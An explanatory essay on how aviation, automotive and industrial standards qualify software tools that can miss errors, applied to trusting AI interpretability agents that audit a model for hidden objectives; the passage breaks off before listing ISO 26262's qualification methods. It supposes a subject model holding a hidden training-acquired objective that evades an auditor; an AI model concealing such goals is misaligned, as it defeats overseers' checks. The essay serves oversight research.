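# Software tool qualification standards as a precedent for trusting AI interpreters

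## Background: software tools that can miss errors, and AI interpreters

Tool qualification is how engineers who build safety-critical software gather evidence that they can rely on a software tool, for a stated use, without checking its output by other means. Suppose a team runs a checking program on the control software for a car's brakes, and the program finds no faults. Safety standards for cars, like those for aircraft and industrial equipment, allow the team to skip the manual review for the same faults under certain conditions, even though engineers know the program can miss some.

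An AI interpreter, or interpretability agent, is a newer kind of tool. It is a language-model agent that investigates another model (the subject model) using that model's internals and reports its findings in words. If an interpreter reports no sign of a hidden objective in the subject model, the developer faces the same question of which other checks, if any, the report can replace.

### Inserted errors and missed errors

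In safety engineering, a software tool is a program that people use to develop or check a product but that is not part of the product. A compiler translates programmers' source code into the instructions a processor runs. A coding-rule checker lists the places where the source code breaks the project's rules, such as a ban on a risky language feature. A test-coverage tool records which parts of the program the tests have run, so that engineers can see what remains untested.

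A faulty compiler can put a fault into the finished program that was never in the source code (an inserted error). A faulty rule checker or coverage tool doesn't change the program, but it can fail to report a fault that is already there (a missed error). EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a talk for the certification company UL Solutions, makes the same distinction. The talk gives an optimising compiler, which rearranges code to make it run faster, as an example of a tool that can introduce errors. Its examples of tools that can only fail to reveal defects include coverage measurement and static analysis, which examines code without running it and includes rule checking.

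An error that a tool misses does harm when people rely on the tool's output. For example, if a coverage tool wrongly marks a branch of the program as tested, nobody writes the missing test, and any fault in that branch ships with the product. If the engineers had ignored the tool and reviewed the branch anyway, the tool's mistake would have done no harm. The danger therefore depends on the credit that the project takes, meaning the checks that it skips or counts as done because it used the tool.

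Tools also raise false alarms, but the harm is mostly the time spent dismissing them. Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* reproduces a clause of the automotive standard, and that clause covers only whether a malfunctioning tool can "introduce or fail to detect errors".

### The equal-confidence principle

The purpose of tool qualification under DO-178C, the aviation standard for airborne software, is to ensure that a tool provides "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process it eliminates, reduces or automates, as worded in *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from LDRA, a vendor of testing tools. According to Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, the committee that revised the standard thought automated tools could be more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis. It wanted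 to encourage projects to use them, provided that the tools were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced.

The tool is therefore compared with the process it replaces, including that process's errors. A reviewer reading thousands of lines of code also overlooks things, so a rule checker can be an acceptable substitute without being perfect. This is how a standard written for aircraft can let engineers rely on a tool they expect to miss something occasionally.

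A tool that replaces nothing therefore needs no qualification. Under the aviation rules that Lawford quotes, a tool needs qualification when a project uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process and nobody verifies its output. ISO 26262, the automotive standard, has a similar condition: the project relies on the tool to work correctly, and nobody examines the relevant outputs. DO-178C treats verification as a combination of reviews, analyses and tests, and notes that testing, in general, cannot show the absence of errors.

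The principle also limits how much a project may skip. Pothon explains that a tool that checks source code against a coding standard earns credit for only one DO-178C objective, that the source code conforms to its standards. The team still has to test the software and check it against its requirements. DO-178C deliberately requires several successive verification checks so that one may catch a fault that another missed. A team that also uses the tool's clean result to justify dropping another check relies on the tool for more, and must supply more evidence if the software is in the most critical category.

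EL-Sayed gives an example of how narrow a clean result can be. Static analysis may find no violations in the source code, but that gives no assurance about faults the compiler introduces when it turns the code into the binary that runs.

### Qualification for a stated use

People in the industry use "a qualified tool" as shorthand, which can mislead. In aviation, Pothon writes, a team qualifies a tool only for use on a specific system, and it must state its intention to do so in that system's certification plan. Companies can reuse much of the evidence, but they cannot qualify a tool once and then use it everywhere without further work, as they would like to.

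LDRA, a tool vendor, agrees that certification authorities handle tool qualification project by project, and that the organisation developing the application must show that a tool is suitable. An approval from a testing body such as TÜV has no bearing on a project under the aviation rules. A vendor can supply a kit of test cases with expected results, which the customer runs to show that the tool works as installed and configured in the customer's own toolchain.

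One of Lawford's examples shows the reason for this strictness. The Tabular Expression Toolbox lets engineers specify software behaviour as tables. It can check that a table covers every possible input and never gives two answers for the same input, and it can also generate code from the table. An engineer who uses it only for checking risks a missed error, such as a gap in the table that the tool fails to report, while one who ships the generated code risks an inserted error. Lawford places these two uses of the same program in different classes, so the evidence the toolbox needs depends partly on how it is used.

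Lawford adds that all three standards allow a team to qualify only some of a tool's features. For automotive software, a project must document how it will use a tool before it can assess the tool. NVIDIA's *Software Tool Usage Analysis*, a worked example under ISO 26262, records each tool's intended purpose, its inputs and outputs, and the procedures and constraints on its use. A tool with a vague purpose is hard to assess this way, because nobody can say which of its errors would matter.

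### The three standards and their integrity levels

All three standards grade their demands by integrity level, a grade of required rigour set by how bad a failure would be.

**DO-178C** covers software in aircraft. RTCA, a US standards body, issued it on 13 December 2011 as the successor to editions dating back to 1982. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. A companion document of the same date, DO-330, gives detailed rules for tools and was written so that other industries could adopt it. The US regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-178C and DO-330 as one means, though not the only means, of complying with airworthiness regulations (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). Software levels run from A, the most demanding, to D. Each project's safety assessment assigns the level according to the severity of the failures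 the software could contribute to.

**ISO 26262** covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. The current edition replaced the first, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), in 2018. Its Part 8 contains the rules on confidence in software tools. The standard uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, and here the letters run the other way, with D the most demanding. A draft third edition of Part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), went out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

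**IEC 61508** is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and committees in particular industries base their own standards on it. Its Safety Integrity Levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. The standard dates from 1998, and IEC (2010) is the second edition of Part 3, which covers software. Voting on a third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. This edition adds an annex of new requirements for tools. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

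EL-Sayed's talk explains why these schemes grade rigour instead of setting a maximum failure rate for the software. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how often. Software fails because of systematic faults, meaning flaws that a person or tool left in it during development, and its assessment is qualitative. A purely statistical demonstration is possible in principle, but the testing would take impractically long. If failures arrive at a constant average rate of one per *T* hours, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours of running is e^(−*t*/*T*). To be 95% confident that the true average is no worse than one failure per *T* hours, a team needs that chance to fall to 0.05, which requires *t* to be about 3*T*. With EL-Sayed's figure for SIL 1, a *T* of one million hours, the team would need three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one machine. For 99%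 confidence it would need 4.6 million hours, and moving up to SIL 2 multiplies the requirement by ten.

So the standards mostly prescribe how carefully people must build and check the software, and they treat the tools the same way. DO-178C requires a tool to provide as much confidence as the human review it replaces, but in practice people judge this from evidence and don't have to measure how many faults the reviewers would have missed.

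### What an interpreter looks at

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the lists in a way determined by the model's weights, which are fixed by training. The numbers the model computes for a particular input are called its activations.

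Single activations are hard to interpret because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that each correspond to one recognisable concept. A common method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Barez notes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that Anthropic has used this method to extract millions of features from a production model, but that not every dictionary entry has a meaning people can understand.

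A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. The components are usually attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and MLPs, which process each position separately.

All this takes more work than asking the model to explain itself. Barez does it anyway, on the grounds that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show the computation that produced its answer.

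### A single run of an interpretability agent

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explains what each component of an already identified circuit does. The agent's working steps are easy to follow. One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

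The agent is a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, with instructions and access to measuring tools. For any prompt, it can request an attention pattern, which shows the earlier tokens that a head draws on. It can apply the logit lens, which converts a layer's intermediate activations into the words they would predict if the model being studied stopped there. It can also run activation patching, which replaces the component's output on one prompt with its output on a different prompt. If the swap changes the model's answer, the component was carrying information that affected the answer.

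To study one component, the agent first reads attention patterns and logit-lens results that the researchers computed in advance for ten prompts. It then writes three to five hypotheses about the component's role and specifies the next experiments, with a reason for each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the results, which the agent uses to revise its hypotheses and request more experiments.

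The agent can also write its own prompts. To test whether a head responds only to acts of giving, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". To test whether the head depends on human names, it wrote a prompt about a company sending a proposal to a client.

The choice and number of experiments are not fixed beforehand. The agent decides when to end the run, which it does by giving a final hypothesis and requesting no further experiments. It outputs a short description of the component's function and a summary of the main evidence. Haklay and colleagues counted an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

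### Why "no hidden objective found" is a missed-error problem

An agent of this kind could also investigate whether the subject model has a hidden objective, which is a goal acquired in training that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. The agent can use the same loop of hypothesis, experiment and revision, but it may now conclude that there is nothing to report.

If that verdict is wrong, the subject model is unchanged by the run and still has the objective. The harm comes when somebody relies on the verdict to cancel further investigation or release the model. In the engineers' terms, this is a missed error, the same kind of failure as a rule checker overlooking a violation. An interpreter also makes this error if it reports a harmless peculiarity but misses the real objective.

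A report that finds no problem is also much harder to check than one that finds a problem. If an interpreter reports a hidden objective, it can point to the features and experiments behind the claim, and a researcher can repeat the experiments. If it reports none, a researcher can repeat every experiment, get the same results and still not know whether a different experiment would have exposed one.

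The comparison with the rule checker makes the interpreter look better than it is. A working rule checker applies a fixed list of rules to every line of the code it reads, so when it reports nothing, it has found no violations of those rules anywhere in that code. An agent that picks a dozen or so experiments as it goes along examines only a small part of what it could have, so when it reports no problems, that result applies to that part at most.

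Equal confidence is also awkward to apply, because it requires comparing a tool with the process it replaces. A tool that checks a coding rule can be compared with manual review. For an interpreter that looks for hidden objectives, a developer first has to say what process its verdict would replace, such as an investigation by human researchers or a round of behavioural tests, and how good that process is at finding hidden objectives.

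All of this assumes that the interpreter only reads and reports. The agent that Barez proposes would also permanently edit the subject model, using a method the agent chose, so it could insert errors as well as miss them.

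## Deciding how much qualification a tool needs

Before gathering evidence about a tool, a team has to work out how much the standard requires. DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 each have a classification procedure for this. The procedures use much the same facts, such as whether the tool can insert errors and whether anything else would catch its mistakes, but combine them differently. As a result, if users come to rely more heavily on an analyser for the same job, it can need more evidence under one standard but not under another.

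### DO-178C: three criteria and five levels

The aviation procedure starts by deciding whether a tool needs qualification at all, which depends on whether anybody verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, explains that an independent check of the output is enough verification for a tool that can insert errors. Compilers usually don't need qualification because the team tests the compiled program.

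A tool that can only miss errors also needs no qualification if somebody independently verifies its output, but in this case the verification must cover the activity that the tool took over. For a rule checker, that more or less means reviewing the code by hand, which removes most of the reason for buying one.

Every other tool needs a tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the most evidence) to TQL-5 (the least). The team first decides which of three criteria fits its use of the tool. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study that reconstructs the reasoning implicit in DO-178C and DO-330, quote all three:

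- **Criterion 1** covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error. A program that generates source code from design diagrams is an example.
- **Criterion 2** covers a tool that automates a verification process and could miss an error, where the team also uses the tool's output to justify cutting something else. That may be a different verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
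- **Criterion 3** covers a tool that, "within the scope of its intended use, could fail to detect an ...", when the team cuts nothing else because of it.

The team then finds the row for the criterion and the column for the software level:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
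| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

In its paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives at TQL-1, the top of the scale, and 14 at TQL-5, the bottom. At TQL-5, the team can treat the tool as a black box and needs no records of how its developer built it. Most tools are TQL-5, according to the paper.

The bottom row is the same for every software level, so a rule checker for Level A software, where a failure could be catastrophic, needs the same grade of evidence as one for Level D.

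The project team proposes the tool's qualification level, and the regulator checks it. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, tells them to confirm that the level fits both how the project uses the tool and the level of the software.

### Why dropping another check raises the level

Criterion 2 was new in DO-178C. The previous edition, DO-178B, had only "development tools", which could insert errors, and "verification tools", which could miss them. It treated all verification tools alike, whatever the team did with their results. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) records a complaint that these labels could suggest functions a tool didn't have. DO-178C dropped the labels and divided the old verification tools according to the credit the team claims.

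Pothon distinguishes criterion 3 from criterion 2 by whether the team claims credit only for the item the tool examines or produces. For example, if a tool writes test procedures from test cases and the team claims credit only for the correctness of those procedures, the tool falls under criterion 3. It falls under criterion 2 if the team claims credit for objectives beyond the data the tool directly verified.

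Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, gives an example from model-based development. A team tests a model of the software, and a qualified generator turns the model into code. If the team then does less verification of the generated code because the model passed its tests, the tool that tested the model falls under criterion 2.

One program can fall under either criterion, depending on which other checks the team keeps. For example, a team might replace a manual search of source code with an analyser that looks for overflows, which are calculations whose results are too large for the memory set aside for them. If the team still runs tests with extreme input values, those tests may find an overflow that the analyser misses. If the team drops the tests because the analyser reported nothing, the analyser misses the same overflows as before, but more of them reach the aircraft.

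A team that claims criterion 2 credit removes one of DO-178C's successive checks, which Pothon calls filters. The team is claiming that the tool is thorough enough to make that check unnecessary, which needs stronger support than the claim that the tool does its own job.

Cutting a development step has the same effect. If programmers leave out a run-time overflow guard because the analyser found no overflows, nothing in the finished software will catch one that the analyser missed.

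The extra requirement is modest and applies only at Levels A and B, where the tool moves from TQL-5 to TQL-4. At TQL-4, the evidence must include a description of all the tool's functions and verification that the tool matches it. According to Pothon, the requirement was not meant to prevent the use of such tools. A team without the necessary records can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, claim only the narrower credit, and keep the check it had hoped to drop. For a commercial tool, the team can also supply the missing records itself.

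The change affected tools already in service. The FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), which the agency has since replaced, allowed a project to keep its DO-178B process for a verification tool that needed only TQL-5. If the tool now needed TQL-4, the project had to qualify it again.

At Levels C and D, criterion 2 doesn't change the tool's qualification level, so a team can use the tool's result to justify dropping another check and still qualify the tool at TQL-5. The reasoning about filters applies equally to Level C software, so the table must reflect a decision that the smaller consequences of failure don't justify the extra work.

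### ISO 26262: tool impact and error detection

Clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8 combines ratings of a tool on two scales, both for its documented use and configuration. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, warns that changing even one compiler option can matter, because a static analyser configured for the wrong variant of C analyses the wrong code.

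**Tool impact (TI)** records whether a tool malfunction could introduce, or fail to detect, an error in a safety-related item. The team assigns TI1 if it can argue that neither is possible, and TI2 otherwise. A compiler, which can introduce errors, and a rule checker, which can miss them, are therefore both TI2, although DO-178C puts them in different categories.

**Tool error detection (TD)** rates how confident the team is that its process will prevent the malfunction or catch the resulting wrong output. TD1 means high confidence and TD2 means medium confidence. TD3 covers all other cases, including those where the team can't determine how likely prevention or detection is.

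Together they give the tool confidence level:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, whatever the ASIL. At TCL2 or TCL3, the team must qualify the tool, and the standard recommends methods based on both the TCL and the ASIL.

The name "tool confidence level" is confusing. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, while Bagnara's slides describe the same class as low. Siemens means the team's existing confidence that an error won't get through, whereas Bagnara means the confidence in the tool itself that still has to be established.

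Siemens also objects to advertisements saying that a tool has "achieved" TCL2. A TCL classifies a tool in a particular use, so a customer whose process has fewer checks than the vendor assumed may have to put the tool in a higher class, regardless of the certificate.

### The detection rating is a judgement

For any TI2 tool, the TD rating alone determines the result. It is also the least well-defined part of the scheme. "High" and "medium" confidence have no numerical definitions, so two competent engineers could rate the same process differently without either breaking a rule.

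Siemens, which sells chip-design software, calls TD subjective and says that a vendor of such tools would find it hard to claim TD1 without substantial evidence. *FPGA Development Tools Qualification for ISO26262* (Sharanbasappa and Venkatesh, 2016) makes the broader criticism that the standard gives no specific method, so the resulting classification is "likely subjective". The team that rates the tool also has an incentive to choose TD1, because that rating spares it the cost of qualification.

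In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues at the tool-qualification company Validas and the chipmaker Infineon reply in detail by breaking the rating into many smaller claims that other people can check. The team lists every tool in its process, each use of the tool, the files that each use reads and writes, and what could go wrong. It then matches every potential error with a check that would detect it or a restriction that would prevent it, and gives each of these its own tool error detection (TD) rating. A program computes the tool confidence level (TCL) from these ratings, using the worst rating at each level from the individual error up to the tool.

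Their small example has three tools: a test automation tool, a compiler, and a platform that runs the tests. If the compiler garbles the product's code, the test automation tool will very likely detect the error, because it compares the program's outputs with reference values. But the compiler could also garble the test program, and a faulty product might then pass. Or the test automation tool could report the wrong coverage, so that nobody notices the untested code. The original process has no countermeasure for either of these errors. One remedy is to repeat the test run before release with a different compiler and a different coverage tool.

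The program can also use the model to check some of the team's claims. For example, one step cannot detect another step's error if no file passes between them, so the program blocks any claim that it does.

Slotosch and colleagues applied the method to a real automotive process with 37 tools and 136 uses. Developers who used the tools reviewed the draft and confirmed, rejected or added potential errors and countermeasures. With only the checks already in place, 11 tools were rated TCL2 or TCL3 and would have needed qualification. The team then added more checks, most of which took little effort, such as having someone inspect a log of the commands sent to the compiler. These lowered ten of the 11 tools to TCL1, while one stayed at TCL2.

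The paper overstates the time its method saves by a little. It compares 60 days of work with the 120 days needed to qualify the 12 tools flagged by a ready-made classification from the literature. But the 60 days include analysis of only the 25 tools that the ready-made classification could handle. At the paper's average of two days per tool, analysing all 37 takes 74 days, and qualifying the remaining tool brings the total to 84. The method still saves time if qualification really takes ten days per tool, as the paper assumes.

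This partly answers the objection, because it makes the judgement much easier to challenge. A reviewer who doubts the compiler's rating can ask whether a person reading a long log would spot one wrong option. But the rating for the log inspection is still an opinion, and ten tools avoided qualification on the basis of such ratings. Planting wrong options in the logs and counting how many the readers catch would replace the opinion with a measurement, but the paper reports no such trial.

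### IEC 61508: three classes

Clause 7.4.4 of IEC 61508 Part 3, in the 2010 edition, has the simplest procedure. As EL-Sayed sets it out, the class depends on what the tool's output can do to the safety software:

- **T1** tools produce nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. Examples are a text editor and a requirements tool that generates no code.
- **T2** tools support testing or verification. Their errors can leave a defect unrevealed but cannot create one in the executable software. Static analysers are in this class.
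- **T3** tools produce output that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code, as an optimising compiler does.

Two engineers will rarely disagree about a tool's class, which is an advantage over the TD rating, but the classes leave out a lot. EL-Sayed complains that the demands on T2 and T3 tools don't increase in proportion to the SIL, and that the standard doesn't require an analysis of what a tool's errors could do. For example, a requirements tool is T1 and needs no qualification, yet if it silently loses a safety requirement, the programmers may never implement that requirement.

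Slotosch and colleagues add that the standard classifies each tool in isolation. Putting good checks after a T3 tool therefore doesn't remove the need to qualify it, though it could under ISO 26262.

The third edition moves towards the automotive approach. IEC's 2025 committee draft has a clause on classifying a tool "in the usage context". In an earlier version of the scheme, which EL-Sayed presented in November 2024, the team grades the tool's impact class from 1 to 3, roughly like T1 to T3, and its functional safety impact from 1 to 4. The team also assigns a TD rating. A table then converts all three ratings into a required level of confidence from 1 to 4, or no requirement in the mildest cases.

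That draft defines TD by where the check happens. A tool gets TD1 if the team detects its errors by checking the tool's direct input or output, TD2 if the team detects them by checking data derived from these, and TD3 if it does neither. An assessor can settle most of this from a diagram of the process, which leaves much less room for opinion. This is possible because the definition ignores how good the check is, so a careless review of the tool's output could rate better than a rigorous test two steps later.

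### One static analyser in two uses

A static analyser that checks C source code for breaches of coding rules and possible overflows illustrates the differences. In the narrow use, its result replaces a manual review for those faults, and the team keeps every test. In the wide use, the team also cites a clean result to justify dropping the overflow tests.

Under DO-178C, the narrow use meets criterion 3, so the analyser is TQL-5 at every software level. The wide use meets criterion 2, which raises it to TQL-4 at Levels A and B.

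Under ISO 26262, the analyser is TI2 in both uses because it can fail to detect an error. The TD rating takes some judgement. In the narrow use, the tests would expose some missed overflows but probably not all, since an overflow may occur only at a few unusual input values. TD2 seems fair, which gives TCL2. In the wide use, those tests are gone. If nothing else in the process looks for overflows, the rating is TD3, which gives TCL3. Bagnara likewise says that using a checker for MISRA C, a widely used set of coding rules, to justify eliminating tests increases the qualification requirements.

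Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the analyser is T2 in both uses, at every SIL. The 2024 draft of the third edition puts it in impact class 2 for both uses. The overflow tests run on the compiled program, which is built from the source code the analyser reads, so the narrow use is TD2 and the wide use is TD3.

| Scheme | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, Levels A and B | TQL-5 | TQL-4 (stricter) |
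| DO-178C, Levels C and D | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| ISO 26262, any ASIL | TCL2 | TCL3 (stricter) |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition, any SIL | T2 | T2 |
| IEC 61508, 2024 draft, safety impact 1 or 2 | confidence 1 | confidence 1 |
| IEC 61508, 2024 draft, safety impact 3 | confidence 2 | confidence 2 |
| IEC 61508, 2024 draft, safety impact 4 | confidence 2 | confidence 3 (stricter) |

Dropping the tests has the strongest effect under ISO 26262. This requires no special rule, because removing a check lowers the chance of catching the tool's mistakes and so worsens the TD rating. DO-178C has a similar effect only through criterion 2, and only for the most critical software. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the analyser's class stays the same, so only the standard's separate testing requirements could discourage dropping the tests.

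If the team went on reviewing all the code by hand, the analyser would need no qualification under DO-178C, so Slotosch and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that classification under that standard doesn't depend on whether another step would catch the tool's errors. Under ISO 26262, the same team could argue for TD1 and hence TCL1. The standards differ in how they treat partial protection. ISO 26262 has a middle rating for a process that would probably catch the error, while DO-178C has no category between verified and unverified output.

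### Why a tool that can only miss errors gets lighter treatment

At Level A, a code generator whose output nobody checks must meet 76 objectives, while a rule checker must meet 14. The Forum for Aeronautical Software points out that TQL-5 tools, such as the rule checker, cannot introduce errors directly into the software. They can therefore do harm only if the product already contains a fault and they fail to report it, whereas a code generator can introduce a fault even when the design is correct.

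If a component contains a fault and the tool misses it, the remaining checks may still find it. Let *p* be the chance that a component contains a fault of the kind the tool looks for, *m* the chance that the tool misses such a fault, and *r* the chance that the remaining checks also miss a fault the tool has missed. The chance that the component ships with an undetected fault of this kind is then *p* × *m* × *r*.

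With invented figures of 1 in 100 for *p*, 1 in 10 for *m* and 1 in 5 for *r*, 2 in every 10,000 components would ship with a fault. If the team drops the remaining checks, *r* becomes 1 and the figure rises to 10 in 10,000. Criterion 2 addresses this increase in risk. For a tool that inserts faults, the calculation leaves out *p*. If such a tool put a fault in 1 component in 10, and the remaining checks missed 1 in 5 of those faults, 200 in 10,000 components would ship with a fault.

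The calculation makes the tool look better than it is if the team measures *m* and *r* separately and assumes that they are independent. An overflow that occurs only for a rare combination of inputs may be hard for both the analyser and the tests to find. If the tests miss 3 in 5 of the faults that the analyser missed, the original 2 in 10,000 becomes 6 in 10,000. Slotosch and colleagues recommend a second tool as a check on the first, but they warn that the two may fail together because tools from different companies may contain the same commercial parser (the component that reads the code).

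The three standards differ in how they treat tools that can miss errors but not insert them. IEC 61508 requires evidence that every T3 tool conforms to its specification, and EL-Sayed's summary attaches this requirement only to that class. In the 2024 draft, a tool with the highest safety impact and no later check on its output needs confidence level 4 if it can insert errors and level 3 if it can only miss them. ISO 26262 doesn't distinguish between the two types of error. Both a compiler and a tool that can only miss faults get lighter treatment if the team can show that other checks would catch the resulting errors.

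The argument for leniency also depends on *p* being small, which is a reasonable assumption for code that trained engineers have written to a coding standard. If half the components contained a fault, the same analyser, backed by the same tests, would let through 100 faulty components in every 10,000. A team that cannot estimate *p*, such as one checking a language model for hidden objectives, has no grounds for assuming that it is small.

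## Producing the evidence for a tool that can miss errors

Once a team knows its tool's level, and the tool can only miss errors, the aviation procedure mainly requires the team to state in writing what the tool is supposed to do and to run a set of tests with known answers. The automotive and industrial standards also accept other kinds of evidence, some of which don't involve testing the tool.

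### The user's tasks at TQL-5

At TQL-5, the user can do all the work, without any data from the tool's developer. Pothon explains that the committee didn't want to raise the bar for checking tools. The tasks are:

1. **Establish the need.** The project's certification plan names the tool, the credit the team claims for it and the resulting level.
2. **Write the tool operational requirements.** They state what the tool must do, on what inputs and in what environment, and need to cover only the functions that the project relies on.
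3. **Install the tool** on the computers and with the settings that the project will use.
4. **Verify the tool** by checking, in that environment, that it meets the written requirements.
5. **Validate the requirements and the tool.** The team reviews whether the requirements cover the job, then runs the tool to see whether it meets the project's needs, including any that nobody wrote down.
6. **Analyse known problems** for their effect on the operational requirements.
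7. **Keep control of the result.** The team archives the tool and its qualification data, and quality assurance staff confirm that the work followed the plans.

Validation is needed because a checker can pass every test of its written requirements and still miss errors if those requirements are incomplete. *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that reviewers must confirm that the requirements cover the whole process the tool will eliminate, reduce or automate. For example, if human reviewers used to check 150 rules and the requirements cover only 140, people still have to check the other ten.

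The wording of the requirements also matters. Under DO-330, good requirements are "complete, accurate, verifiable, and consistent", a phrase that FAS's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) discusses. A requirement to "find dangerous code" isn't verifiable, because no test result could show whether the tool had met it.

The known-problems task was new in DO-330 and applies at every level. Pothon concedes that it may be difficult without data from the vendor. The committee included it anyway because a known limitation may reduce the credit the team can claim.

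TQL-5 requires little paperwork. DO-330's objectives for planning the tool's development don't apply at this level, as FAS notes, and the team needs no separate qualification plan. But according to FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), the certification plan must then include some of what the qualification plan would have contained, including an overview of the tool, a list of the evidence the team will produce, the division of responsibilities, and anything unusual, such as reliance on service history or the means of ensuring that the tool is deterministic.

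### A coding-rule checker at TQL-5

Suppose a team writes Level B flight software in C under the MISRA C:2023 coding rules. It wants a checker to replace manual review for rule violations, and it will keep all its tests. This is the narrow use described in the previous section, so the checker is TQL-5.

A team first needs to establish which rules its checker covers. Perforce's *MISRA C:2023 Rule Enforcement*, a datasheet for the analyser Klocwork, gives a total of 221 rules. Static analysis cannot enforce 21 of them, and Klocwork 2023.4 enforces 154 of the other 200. A team using that version would therefore have to list the rules it relies on the tool for, instead of claiming credit for "MISRA compliance". It would cover the 67 rules that the tool doesn't enforce by other means, or justify leaving them out.

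The operational requirements for such a checker might include these (the examples are invented, but the two rules are real):

| | Requirement | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Report every `#include` line whose header name contains a quotation mark, a backslash or a comment marker (Rule 20.2) | One name with each forbidden item; several legal names |
| R2 | Report every function that calls itself, directly or through other functions (Rule 17.2) | A function that calls itself; a loop of three functions in separate files; a chain of calls with no loop |
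| R3 | List any file that the checker could not read completely | A file with a syntax error; a file whose header is missing |
| R4 | List every comment in the code that switches off a warning | A rule breach with such a comment beside it |
| R5 | Meet R1 to R4 with the project's C dialect, compiler options and build server | All the tests above, run in that setup |

R3 and R4, which do not concern any coding rule, guard against the checker giving a clean report when it never analysed the code or when a programmer had told it to ignore a breach.

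The open-source analyser Cppcheck has a public file of tests like these, in which a comment on each test line gives the rule the line should trigger, or "no warning". The line `#include "path\file.h"` should trigger Rule 20.2 because of the backslash. The line `#include /*abc*/ "file.h"` should trigger nothing, because the comment is outside the header name. The tests need legal lines as well because a useless checker that flagged every line would never miss a breach.

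The same file also contains a wrong expected answer. It marks a header name containing a comma as a breach of Rule 20.2, although the rule doesn't forbid commas. Somebody seems to have read the commas between the forbidden characters as forbidden too. This mistake only causes false alarms, but a misreading that left out a forbidden character would cause missed errors, and the checker would still pass its tests. A team that uses a vendor's tests therefore has to compare the expected answers with the rules.

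Few teams would want to write all the tests themselves. Bagnara, whose company sells a rule checker, estimates that a MISRA checker needs thousands of tests and a compiler tens of thousands, and that a good vendor's kit cuts the work by a factor of ten to a hundred. LDRA's kit has a separate part for programming rules. AbsInt's *Qualification Support Kits for aiT* describes kits that start with the operational requirements and the conditions under which the tool's results are valid, including hardware options and code constructs that the tool doesn't support.

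Suppose one of the vendor's listed known problems is that the checker can miss recursion when a function is called through a pointer. The team can still use the tool if it bans such calls, or if it narrows R2 and has reviewers look for recursion wherever the code uses function pointers. Either way, the team has qualified a tool it knows can miss errors, but only for work where that weakness doesn't matter.

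None of this measures the checker's miss rate. Test writers design qualification tests to cover each rule and its awkward cases, so passing 3,000 of them shows only that the checker handles the situations the writers thought of. If the checker instead caught all of 3,000 breaches drawn at random from those programmers really commit, the team could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below about 1 in 1,000.

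### What TQL-4 adds

If the team moves to the wide use, which requires TQL-4, the evidence must cover the whole tool, including functions the team never asked for. Pothon lists a full description of the tool's functions (the tool requirements), verification against that description, and more detail about the tool's architecture.

An unrequested function can make a tool miss errors. Suppose the rule checker saves time by skipping files that haven't changed since its last run. The user's operational requirements don't mention this feature, and tests on fresh files never trigger it. If it has a fault, the checker may skip a file that has changed and report nothing. At TQL-4, the tool requirements must include the feature. Because it doesn't trace to any operational requirement, someone must then analyse whether it could affect the outputs the user expects.

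Most of this work needs knowledge of the tool's design, so for commercial tools DO-330 splits it between vendor and user. The vendor writes its own version of the operational requirements, develops the tool and verifies it. The user adds the project's limits and needs and does the validation. Even at TQL-4, DO-330 doesn't set a maximum miss rate or require the team to estimate one.

### The four methods in ISO 26262

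For a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four methods, and the team chooses one or more:

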